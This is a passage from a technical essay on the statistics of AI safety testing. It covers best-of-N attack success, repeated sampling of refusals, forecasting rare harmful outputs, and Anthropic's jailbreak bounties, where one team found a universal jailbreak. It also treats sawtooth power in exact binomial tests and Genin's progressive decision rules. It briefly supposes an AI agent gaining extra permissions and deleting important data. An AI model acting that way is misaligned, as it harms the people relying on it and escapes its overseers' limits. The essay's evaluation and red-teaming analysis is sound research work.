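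Even when two success rates are measured over the same number of attempts, their ranking may not hold for a different number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other method. A defence that looks better after one attempt per request could likewise be worse after 1,000.

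### What repeated sampling has found

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much models' responses vary when they get the same prompt repeatedly. The study used 876 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses.

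For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. When compared with the majority of five responses at the same temperature, a single response matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one response per request is not enough for a reliable safety assessment and recommends at least three when responses come from several temperatures.

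This conclusion is right for labelling individual requests, but it doesn't follow for estimating a model's overall failure rate. Over hundreds of requests, unusually bad responses to some requests tend to offset unusually good responses to others, so one response per request still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate. Three responses per request are far too few to support a claim about persistent attackers, and the majority label is the wrong measure. If a model complies with a request in two of 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that produces only refusals would match it. Three responses drawn at random from those 20 would miss both failures 72% of the time.

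Larsen also calculated how soon an attacker could expect a first success. Across the four models, 454 combinations of model and request (13% of the total) produced compliance at least once, and the median for these was two attempts. But the lowest nonzero failure rate that 20 responses can show is one in 20. Requests with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mostly have shown no failure and been left out of the calculation, so the median describes only the easiest targets.

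Instability varied by topic. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen found that 89% of 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. This is some evidence that real models respond less consistently on some topics than on others, and that an evaluator who leaves out one topic can misjudge the risk from repeated attempts.

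In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used fewer prompts and more repetitions. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, each answered about 90 risky prompts. Broadwater compared three responses per prompt with 100, both at temperature zero, and also collected 50 and 20 responses per prompt at two higher temperatures. Every model failed at least once on more prompts with 100 responses than with three.

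That result was almost guaranteed, because prompts that sometimes fail have more chances to do so in 100 responses. The share of prompts with no failures therefore falls even if the estimated failure rate doesn't change. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which appears to be a shorter account of the same study, concludes that testing each prompt only a few times "systematically underestimates operational risk". Such testing does underestimate the number of prompts that can fail, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate, since the third response to a prompt is as likely to fail as the hundredth.

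Broadwater also found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, though this stability applies only to the prompts tested. By one definition of failure, Gemma failed on 19.5% of its 9,000 responses to 90 prompts. The standard error would be 0.4 percentage points if all the responses were independent trials, but 4.2 points if each prompt always or never produced a failure.

The definition of failure made a bigger difference than that. Counting only harmful responses, Broadwater found failure rates of 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, so Gemma's rate was about four times as high. Gemma's rate was 11 times as high when responses that should have been refusals also counted. Adding gibberish reduced the ratio to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced much more of it. Broadwater multiplies such rates by the number of requests a deployed model receives to forecast the number of incidents.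 For 100,000 requests, counting only harmful responses gives about 5,400 incidents for Gemma and 1,300 for GPT-OSS. These forecasts assume requests like the test prompts, but ordinary users mostly ask for less risky things.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

An evaluator who has m responses to each prompt can estimate the chance of a failure within K attempts directly, as long as K is no larger than m. Suppose c of the m responses to a prompt were failures. The estimate for that prompt is the chance that K responses drawn at random from the m include at least one of them:

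$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}$$

Averaging this estimate over the prompts gives an unbiased result, however much the model's failure rate varies between prompts. When K is larger than m, the formula no longer works, and the evaluator has to make assumptions about failures too rare to have appeared in the samples.

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of an attack on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Their method, called SABER, chooses the α and β that make the observed success counts most probable. For large K, the expected attack success rate is then approximately

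$$ASR_K \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}K^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Usually they start from the rate already measured with m attempts and use only α to extend it:

$$ASR_K \approx 1-(1-ASR_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 87% if α is 0.5 and 68% if α is 0.1. Risk therefore grows more slowly from that point when α is smaller. Feng and colleagues mistakenly state the opposite at one place in their paper, though their formulas are correct.

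The test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points because it puts the risk at zero for any request with no success in 100 attempts. SABER's largest error was six points. It underestimated the risk in nine of the 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader, which is worse for a safety test than overestimating it.

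Extrapolating only tenfold limits how wrong the forecast can be, while larger extrapolations depend more heavily on the Beta curve. The curve approaches 100% as K grows, so it will eventually overestimate the risk if some requests can never succeed. The method can also miss a risk entirely. Suppose half of the 159 requests have a success probability of one in 10,000 per attempt and the other half can't succeed. With 100 attempts on each request, there is a 45% chance of seeing no successes, which would leave no data to fit the curve to. Yet with 10,000 attempts per request, the attack would succeed on about 32% of them. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe only the chosen requests with the chosen attack, model and grader, so a forecast may not apply to a different set.

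SABER concerns repeated attempts at the same requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a released model receives many new requests. They assign each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small but measurable probability even if none of its sampled responses were harmful. In most of their experiments, they didn't need to sample because they could directly compute the probability that the model would produce a specified harmful text.

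The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tails of distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. For this shape, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

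$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. With 1,000 test queries, for example, the extended line gives the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

Such forecasts were made for two Claude models and the corresponding base models, using requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average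 covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

The forecast uses only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Even when this holds, the test can miss a separate group of very dangerous queries. If one query in 50,000 belongs to such a group, a test of 1,000 will contain none of them 98% of the time, while 100,000 later queries will include at least one 86% of the time. The ten highest test scores would then fit a straight line that describes the wrong part of the distribution. Adding test queries solves this only if there are enough to include some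 from this group, or if the evaluator deliberately searches for it.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), deals with a single fixed prompt to which the model almost always responds safely. They don't extend a curve. Instead, they make a modified copy of the model that fails much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the change. This is importance sampling, a long-established technique. If p(y) is the original model's probability of an output y, q(y) is the copy's, and Φ(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability from n outputs of the copy is

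$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\Phi(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model fails once in ten million runs, so ordinary sampling would need ten million runs on average to see one failure. If a modified copy makes every failing output a million times as probable, it fails in one run out of ten. A sample of 100 runs from the copy then contains about ten failures. Counting each as one millionth of a failure and dividing the total by 100 gives the correct rate of one in ten million.

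To find such a copy, Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights in small steps. They reward something related to failure that is easier to measure, because at first there are hardly any failures to reward. For an AI agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, they suggest rewarding the delete command, which that failure requires. They also penalize the copy for drifting too far from the original.

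The method relies on the copy covering all the important ways in which the original model can fail. If the original had two ways of failing, one responsible for 99% of the failures, and the copy had learned only the other, almost every test would give an estimate 100 times too low, and repeated tests would agree with each other. Very rarely, a run would fail in the neglected way, receive an enormous weight and push the estimate far too high. As long as the copy gives every possible failure some probability, the estimate is still consistent, but the number of samples needed could be as impractically large as before. Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights can't certify that the copy covers failures nobody has seen.

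The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The probabilities of these events, such as whether certain tokens appear, could be checked independently. For the rarest events, with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation needed to make the copy. On GPT-2, only 128 samples per estimate were enough to keep 95% of estimates within about a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability for events rarer than one in ten million. It is unclear whether the method would find every route by which a large agent could delete a database, and an outside evaluator can't use it without access to the model's weights.

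### A clean result that later testing overturned

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a prototype filter meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving out dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat it. They had ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic counted a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. According to the news site The Decoder, nobody achieved one.

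Anthropic then developed an improved version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, and released a public demonstration. The demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with a question that participants had to get the model to answer. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty programmes, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

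This single success refuted any claim that nobody could find a universal jailbreak for the system, but it was consistent with the limit on the success rate that the bounty could support. If each participant counts as one independent trial, 183 participants without a success give an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a participant succeeds. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, well below that bound. If that had been the true rate all along, 183 participants would still have had a 58% chance of finding no universal jailbreak, so the bounty's result was not good evidence that a few hundred more people would also fail.

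These counts are not good evidence that the improved filter was weaker than the prototype. The bounty had ten questions and lasted two months, while the demonstration had eight questions and lasted one week. The participants were different people, some worked in teams, and the system had changed. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about mismatched quantities like these. Even without these mismatches, the difference between no success in 183 and one in 339 could easily be due to chance.

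Anthropic has continued to look for jailbreaks. A 22 May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced that a later bounty had ended and that its participants would move on to testing the filters protecting Claude Opus 4, then a new model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now invites reports of universal jailbreaks in deployed systems and occasionally tests filters before launch. After Anthropic changes the model or its filters, earlier failed attempts are evidence about the new system only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

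## Choosing a decision rule that does not get worse with more data

Under the 3% rule from the first example, adding one prompt to a sample of 100 made the evaluator much less likely to catch an unsafe model. The standard tests in statistics textbooks are less crude than that rule, but they have the same problem, even if every trial is independent and the grader never makes a mistake.

### Proving that a model is dangerous

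Suppose a regulator may block a model only if testing shows that it fails on more than 1% of requests. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1% and counts the failures in the test. If a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have a 5% chance or less of failing at least that many times, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis and flags the model. Statisticians call this an exact binomial test at the 5% level.

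With 82 prompts, the rule requires three failures, because a model with a 1% failure rate produces three or more in 4.9% of such tests. With 83 prompts, that figure rises to 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit, so the rule requires four.

A model that fails 3% of the time is well above the limit. Increasing the test from 82 to 83 prompts lowers the chance of catching it from 45% to 24%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a drop in the chance of a true verdict a chance reversal.

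To see where the missing 21 points went, compare the two tests on the same run of prompts. If the first 82 responses include four or more failures, both tests flag the model. If they include two or fewer, neither does. The tests can disagree only if there are exactly three. The shorter test then flags the model, while the longer one does so only if the 83rd response is also a failure. The loss is therefore

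$$P(\text{exactly 3 failures in 82}) \times (1-p) = 21.6\% \times 97\% \approx 21\%$$

The 83rd prompt can turn a catch into a miss but never a miss into a catch.

| Prompts | Failures required | False alarms, true rate exactly 1% | Catches, true rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 3 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 83 | 4 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 115 | 4 | 2.9% | 45% |
| 137 | 4 | 5.0% | 59% |
| 138 | 5 | 1.3% | 40% |
| 147 | 5 | 1.7% | 45% |

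The test needs 115 prompts to regain the power it had with 82. At 138 the rule starts to require a fifth failure and the power drops to 40%, so an evaluator who sends 138 prompts is less likely to catch this model than one who sends 82. The power stays above its level at 82 only from 147 prompts on. Yet the rule is consistent for every true rate except exactly 1%.

### Proving that a model is safe

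Reversing the burden of proof means that the model passes only if the evaluator can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This test requires 299 prompts if the evaluator allows no failures and 473 if the evaluator allows one. From 299 to 472 prompts, the rule still allows no failures, so each additional prompt gives a safe model another chance to fail.

| Prompts | Failures allowed | False passes, true rate exactly 1% | Correct passes, true rate 0.1% |
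|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 74% |
| 472 | 0 | 0.9% | 62% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 627 | 1 | 1.3% | 87% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 97% |

A developer whose model is ten times safer than the standard requires would have a better chance of passing with 299 prompts than with 472, and a much better chance with 473 than with either.

Here the chance of a correct verdict falls slowly and then jumps, whereas in the first test it rose slowly and then dropped. The slow fall is easy to overlook because no single extra prompt lowers a safe model's chance by more than about 0.12 percentage points. But from 299 prompts to 472, the chance falls by 12 points for a model with a 0.1% rate and by 17 points for one with a rate of about 0.26%.

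### Failures come in whole numbers

Michael Chernick and Christine Liu described this saw-toothed pattern in 2002 for the standard exact tests of a single proportion. It arises because the cut-off must be a whole number of failures, such as three or four. The actual error rate is therefore usually below the 5% limit, by an amount that depends on the number of trials. As trials are added, the error rate changes gradually while the cut-off stays the same, then jumps when the cut-off moves, and the power jumps with it.

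The documentation for SAS, a statistical software package, gives the example of an airline that has had 30% of its flights on a route arrive late and expects a new scheduling system to reduce this to 20%. The airline wants to observe enough flights to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. This chance, called the power, is 80.4% with 119 flights, but it falls to 76.2% with 122 and rises to 81.2% with 123. The probability of declaring an improvement when there is none also falls and then rises, from 4.8% to 3.3% to 4.7%.

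Those drops in power are only about five points, compared with 21 in the test for a dangerous model. Their size depends on how many failures the rule requires before it flags a model. If the rule requires c failures, raising c by one lowers power by at most about 1/√(2πc). That is 23 points for c = 3, eight points for c = 25 and four points for c = 100. Tests for rare failures therefore have large drops even with many prompts. With a 1% limit, the evaluator needs roughly 5,000 prompts before the largest drop falls below five points.

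Comparisons between two systems have the same problem. The comparison above of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview used Fisher's exact test. In simulations for *Fisher exact scanning for dependency* (2016), the power of that test also went up and down as the sample grew.

The pattern can even appear without any new data. An evaluator who wants to know whether two models' scores really differ can shuffle the labels that say which score belongs to which model, and count how often a random shuffle gives a difference at least as large as the real one. This is a permutation test. With B shuffles, of which m match or beat the real difference, the usual p-value is (m + 1)/(B + 1). *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows that running more shuffles can make the test less likely to detect a real difference, because the permitted number of matches is also a whole number that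 stays flat and then jumps. As an illustration, take data for which a random shuffle has a 2% chance of matching the real difference. At the 5% level, 19 shuffles detect the difference 68% of the time, 38 shuffles 46% of the time, and 39 shuffles 82% of the time. (Trained classifiers can also get worse with more examples, but for different reasons.)

### Progressive rules

A consistent rule can still get worse with more data. Genin (2018) proposes a stricter standard in the philosophy dissertation *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*. Genin calls a consistent rule progressive if its chance of giving the true answer always increases with the sample size, whichever answer is true. People who ask for more samples already assume something close to this.

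A decision rule that never gets worse with more data is usually impossible, as Genin proved. Suppose the evaluator wants the chance of a false alarm to shrink toward zero as the sample grows, even for a model whose failure rate is exactly at the 1% limit. Then at some sample size the test has a chance a of flagging that model, and at some much larger size it has a smaller chance b. A model with a failure rate of 1.0001% gives almost indistinguishable responses, so the test flags it with chances very close to a and b. But this second model is over the limit, so the larger sample makes the correct verdict less likely.

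Genin therefore settles for a weaker property. A rule is α-progressive if increasing the sample size, by any amount, never lowers the chance of a true answer by α or more. With α = 0.05, any drop must be smaller than five percentage points. The exact test for a dangerous model falls far short of this standard, because going from 82 prompts to 83 lowers the chance by 22 points for a model with a rate of about 3.6%.

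An evaluator needs Genin's definition because it covers any two sample sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which summarises this work, gives a formula that limits only the loss from one additional observation. The test for a safe model would satisfy that formula with a limit of five points, because no single extra prompt lowers the chance of a correct verdict by that much at any true rate. But a safe model's chance of passing can fall by 17 points between 299 prompts and 472.

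The main result is that for a wide class of questions, an α-progressive rule exists for every α above zero, however small. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It also assumes that a countable list of observable events can describe the data, that borderline cases of those events have probability zero, and that the possible answers can be put in an order that respects their simplicity. The question of whether a failure rate is above 1% meets all these conditions if the trials are independent. (Genin also proves that every such rule must favour simple hypotheses, which bears on the choice of a default verdict.)

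In the proof, Genin builds such a rule by starting from an ordinary consistent test and looking for a sequence of "good" sample sizes. From each good size to the next, the power falls by less than α, whatever the true rate. If the actual sample size lies between two good sizes, the rule uses only the observations up to the smaller one.

The rule is inefficient, however. The test at the start of Genin's proof has a very strict cut-off because it keeps the sum of the false-alarm probabilities across all sample sizes below a fixed limit. With that limit at 5% and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the test would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 50% chance of catching a model that fails on 3% of prompts. The exact test first reaches that chance with 123 prompts. Genin wanted to show that α-progressive rules exist, not to recommend this one, and the theorem doesn't show that steady progress is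 possible with few prompts.

An α-progressive rule is not necessarily a good one, because the standard limits how far the chance of a correct verdict can fall as samples are added, but not how long the rule can take to become useful. For example, the evaluator from the first section, who passes every model on any sample below a million prompts, could switch to the exact test at the 5% level at that point. For safe models, the chance of a correct verdict would start at 100% and never fall below 95%. For unsafe models, it would start at zero, so it could not fall before the switch, and at a million prompts the drops in the exact test's sawtooth are less than half a percentage point. This absurd rule is therefore α-progressive for α = 0.05.

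Genin's best argument for choosing a rule that does not get worse with more data concerns replication. In the example, researchers test a migraine drug on 100 patients with a method that has a better than 50% chance of detecting a real benefit, and they correctly report one. Someone then proposes repeating the study with 150 patients, but at that size the same method has only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. The second study would be more expensive and less likely to confirm the true result. *Dissertation Abstract*, Genin's summary of the same work, suggests modifying standard methods so that true findings are more likely to replicate.

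The same could easily happen with AI models. Suppose a laboratory flags a model with a true failure rate of 3% after three failures in 82 prompts. An outside evaluator repeats the test with 100 prompts and the same 5% rule, which now requires four failures. The evaluator has only a 35% chance of flagging the model, compared with the laboratory's 45%. If the second test doesn't flag it, many readers will conclude that a bigger study has refuted a smaller one, even though the second test was likely to miss the model from the start. The two organisations would learn more by comparing their failure counts than their verdicts.

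### Whether fewer false alarms make up for the lost power

A defender of the standard tests can reply that nothing has been lost. When the evaluator moves from 82 prompts to 83, the chance of catching the 3% model falls by 21 percentage points, but the chance of a false alarm for a model at exactly 1% also falls, from 4.9% to 1.0%. The test now requires stronger evidence to declare danger, which benefits developers of acceptable models.

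This is correct but incomplete. The data from 83 prompts can't be less informative than the data from 82, since an evaluator can ignore the last response. The drop in power comes from the stricter rule. Whether that rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the evaluator is equally likely to face a model with a rate of 3% and one with a rate of exactly 1%, the stricter test is better only if a false alarm does more than five times as much harm as a missed danger. Most acceptable models will also be some way below the limit, where there are few false alarms to avoid. For a model with a rate of 0.5%, the stricter rule reduces the chance of a false alarm from 0.8% to 0.1%. Losing 21 percentage points of power for that reduction seems like a very bad trade.

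The reply is more convincing when the evaluator has to prove safety. Raising the requirement from 299 clean prompts to 472 lowers the chance that the model with the 0.1% rate passes by 12 percentage points, and lowers the chance that a model at exactly 1% wrongly passes from 5.0% to 0.9%. If these two models are equally likely, the longer test is better for anyone who thinks a false pass is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm, as many people would for dangerous capabilities.

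But an evaluator who wants that protection should explicitly set a stricter limit on false passes. Limiting them to 1% takes 459 prompts with no failures, and everyone can then see what standard the model had to meet. If the evaluator sets a 5% limit and happens to collect 472 prompts, the test is stricter than that limit requires, and adding one more prompt loosens it again, though nobody chose either change.

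### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose a sample size at a peak of the power curve. For the test that has to prove danger, the peaks come just before each drop, at 82, 137 and 198 prompts. For the test that has to prove safety, they come just after each jump, at 299, 473 and 628. SAS points out that the peaks are at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate is, because they depend only on where the cut-off changes. An evaluator can therefore find them without knowing anything about the model.

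The peaks are narrow, though. If the evaluator plans for 473 prompts and a technical fault makes one response unusable, the sample drops to 472 and the safe model's chance of passing falls from 92% to 62%. Planning for 500 prompts gives a 91% chance of passing and leaves room to lose 27 responses. The test that has to prove danger needs its margin below 137 prompts, because one prompt more than that cuts its power from 59% to 40%.

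Genin's method of going back to the last good size works for samples that already exist, but it would be hard to defend in public. An evaluator with 400 responses might use only the first 299. If those are all harmless, the rule passes the model even if the 350th response was harmful. But one failure in 400 gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the failure rate, so the full sample would not have ruled out a rate of 1%. Fixing the number of prompts before collecting them is much better, and it also avoids the temptation to extend a sample after seeing the results.

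The evaluator could also randomize the verdict when the number of failures falls on the boundary. With 83 prompts, the evaluator would always flag a model with four or more failures and flag one with exactly three failures 98% of the time. This brings the false-alarm probability at a 1% rate to exactly 5%, and the chance of catching the 3% model back to 45%. The power of the best test of this kind can't fall as the sample grows, because an evaluator with one more response could ignore it and still have a valid 5% test, and the best test must do at least as well. This doesn't contradict Genin's impossibility result, which applies only to tests whose false-alarm probability shrinks toward zero.

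Randomizing borderline verdicts is mathematically the neatest solution, but I doubt any regulator would accept it. With 100 prompts, three failures would lead to a flag about 52% of the time, so two developers with identical results could get opposite verdicts by chance. People would also be tempted to repeat the random draw if they disliked the verdict.

A more conventional precaution is to calculate the whole power curve before testing, using exact binomial probabilities instead of the common normal approximation. In SAS's airline example, one normal approximation gives a sample size of 119 flights, which is a local peak in the exact power curve. Another, which includes a correction meant to improve it, gives 129, where the exact power is 79.4%, just below the 80% target. The power stays above 80% only from 130 flights on.

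The normal approximation is worse for small samples. A'Hern (2001) discusses medical trials that have to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 5%, with 90% power and a 5% limit on false positives. A standard procedure based on the approximation gives a sample size of 34 patients. With that many patients and the best cut-off, five successes, the exact power is only 84%, and reaching 90% takes 38 patients. Evaluators who would rather not do these calculations can use the tables in Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, which list the sample sizes that give 80% power at the 5% level.

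The curve is easy to compute, but its height depends on a guess about the true rate. With 119 flights, the airline's power is about 92% if the new rate of late arrivals is 18%, and 62% if it is 22%. Here, a guess that is off by two points in either direction affects power far more than the saw teeth do. For rare failures, the teeth are higher, so an evaluator has to consider both.

Finally, the evaluator can report an interval instead of a binary verdict. Three failures in 82 prompts give a one-sided 95% lower limit of 1.004% on the failure rate, and three in 83 give 0.992%. The extra prompt flips the verdict but barely changes the interval, so a reader can see that the evidence is nearly the same. An interval also gives more information than a pass. After 472 clean responses, the upper limit is 0.63%, while a pass would report only that the failure rate is below 1%.

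Planning for an interval means choosing a sample large enough to make the interval narrow or the estimate accurate. *Exact sample size determination for binomial experiments* (Rahme and Joseph, 1998) considers samples large enough that the estimate will probably fall within a chosen distance of the true rate. Even with this goal, adding one prompt can sharply reduce the chance of meeting it. If the true rate is 2%, the chance that the estimate is within one percentage point of it is 73% with 100 prompts but 46% with 101, because one failure in 100 is exactly 1%, while one in 101 is just under 1% and falls outside the range. The typical error of the estimate hardly changes, but the chance drops because each estimate counts only as inside or outside the range.

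Intervals don't remove the problem if somebody later turns them into a decision. A buyer who accepts only models with an upper limit below 1% is in effect applying the 299-prompt test, with the same sawtooth pattern. Somebody will usually set such a cutoff, because people need to decide whether to release or buy a model, but the interval at least shows them how close the result was to it.

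## Choosing the default verdict: the case for simple hypotheses

One version of the exact tests requires the evaluator to prove danger, and the other requires the evaluator to prove safety. With a modest sample, the evaluator often can't prove either, so someone has to choose a default verdict in the meantime. This choice is hardest after a clean result, which is consistent with both "no input triggers this failure" and "some input does".

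Suppose a model has access to a password, and an evaluator wants to know whether any input makes the model reveal it. For simplicity, assume that the model always gives the same response to the same input, and that the evaluator is working through a list of every possible input. After 5,000 inputs, the model hasn't revealed the password.

### Verifiable and falsifiable hypotheses

A hypothesis is verifiable if some finite set of observations would rule out all its rivals, and falsifiable if some such set would rule out the hypothesis itself. If a model leaks a password once, that verifies "some input makes the model reveal the password" and falsifies "no input makes the model reveal the password". No practical number of harmless responses can falsify the first hypothesis or verify the second.

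The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the same asymmetry with ravens. "All ravens are black" corresponds to "no input reveals the password", and a nonblack raven corresponds to a leak. After seeing only black ravens, a bold ornithologist concludes that all ravens are black and keeps this view until a nonblack one turns up. A sceptical ornithologist draws no conclusion until one does, and a contrary ornithologist concludes that a nonblack raven exists.

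Requiring the ornithologist to eventually settle on the truth rules out the sceptic, who never gives an answer if all ravens are black. It doesn't rule out a contrary ornithologist who switches to the bold view only after 10,000 black ravens, because long-run guarantees set no deadline.

### Why leaping to the complex hypothesis can backfire

The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and Konstantin Genin address this weakness by giving the evaluator a second aim, which is to avoid unnecessary changes of verdict on the way to the truth.

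Suppose the password evaluator concludes after 5,000 harmless responses that some input reveals the password. If no input does, the evaluator must eventually drop this verdict or stay wrong forever. Suppose it switches to "no input reveals the password" after 20,000 harmless responses. Input 20,001 could still reveal the password, and the evaluator would then have to return to its first verdict, having given up a correct verdict for a wrong one.

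An evaluator who starts with the verdict "no input causes a leak" changes it once, when a leak appears, and that change is from false to true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a change from true to false regressive. An evaluator who concludes "some input causes a leak" without having seen one, and who follows a consistent rule, risks a regressive change no matter how many responses it takes to switch to "no input causes a leak".

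Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, use this argument to explain how choosing a complex theory can be a mistake even if the theory is true. They also show that, in the worst case, choosing with a random device does no better than always preferring the simpler theory.

But the argument is based only on how often the verdict changes, not on how long each verdict was wrong. If the leak comes on input 20,001, the evaluator who leapt to "some input" was right for 15,000 inputs before switching to the wrong verdict, while the bold evaluator was wrong until the leak. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also consider errors, but only in the worst case, where the leak comes so late that both evaluators are wrong for arbitrarily long. Someone whose main fear is a missed leak could reasonably prefer the evaluator who warned too early.

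### Simplicity ranks

The argument requires a definition of "simple" that doesn't depend on wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one based only on which observations rule out which hypotheses. This kind of simplicity is unrelated to short descriptions or to the simple patterns that neural networks tend to learn.

Suppose an evaluator knows that at most two inputs reveal the password and wants to know how many do. The evaluator ranks the answers by first looking for any that observations could verify. Only "exactly two" qualifies, because after finding one leak, there could still be a second. The evaluator gives it rank 0 and crosses it off. A single leak would then verify "exactly one", which gets rank 1. The remaining answer, "none", gets rank 2.

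| Hypothesis | Becomes verifiable | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two inputs reveal the password | at once, by two leaks | 0 |
| Exactly one does | once "two" is crossed off, by one leak | 1 |
| None does | once "one" is also crossed off | 2 |

A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. (A later passage of the encyclopedia entry reverses this by mistake.) The highest rank is also the maximum number of verdict changes the best rule may need. An evaluator who always reports the number of leaks found so far changes the verdict at most twice, from "none" to "one" to "two". An evaluator who starts with "two" may need three changes, first to "none" after a long run of harmless responses, then to "one" and back to "two" as leaks appear.

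The general result is called an Ockham theorem, after Ockham's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations. A rule minimizes the number of times its answer could change only if every definite answer it gives is the single simplest one that fits the data and it keeps that answer until the data refute it.

If the number of leaks has no limit, the ranking procedure can't start, because no finite set of observations would verify any exact number. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson avoid this by counting up from zero instead. "None" has complexity 0, "one" has complexity 1, and so on without limit. They then compare the worst cases of different rules within each level of complexity.

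### What changes when responses are random

Real models usually generate text partly at random, so one harmless response doesn't show that an input is harmless, and no sample logically excludes any failure rate between 0% and 100%. For this reason, the philosopher Elliott Sober doubted that the argument applies to statistical theories.

Genin replies by weakening the definition of "falsifiable". A hypothesis is statistically falsifiable if, for any error limit, however small, there is a test that wrongly rejects it no more often than the limit allows and, if it is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as the sample grows. "The model fails on at most 1% of requests" meets this definition. "The model fails on more than 1% of requests" doesn't, because no test can almost always reject it at exactly 1% and rarely reject it at rates barely above 1%, where it is true. *On Falsifiable Statistical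 Hypotheses* (2022), also by Genin, proves that the same hypotheses meet several stricter and looser definitions, so the exact definition matters little.

In the statistical setting, the simplest hypotheses are the statistically falsifiable ones, and changes in the chance of a true verdict take the place of changes of verdict. A rule is α-progressive if it is consistent and its chance of a true verdict never falls by α or more as the sample grows. Genin proves that every such rule has at most a chance α of choosing a hypothesis more complex than the truth.

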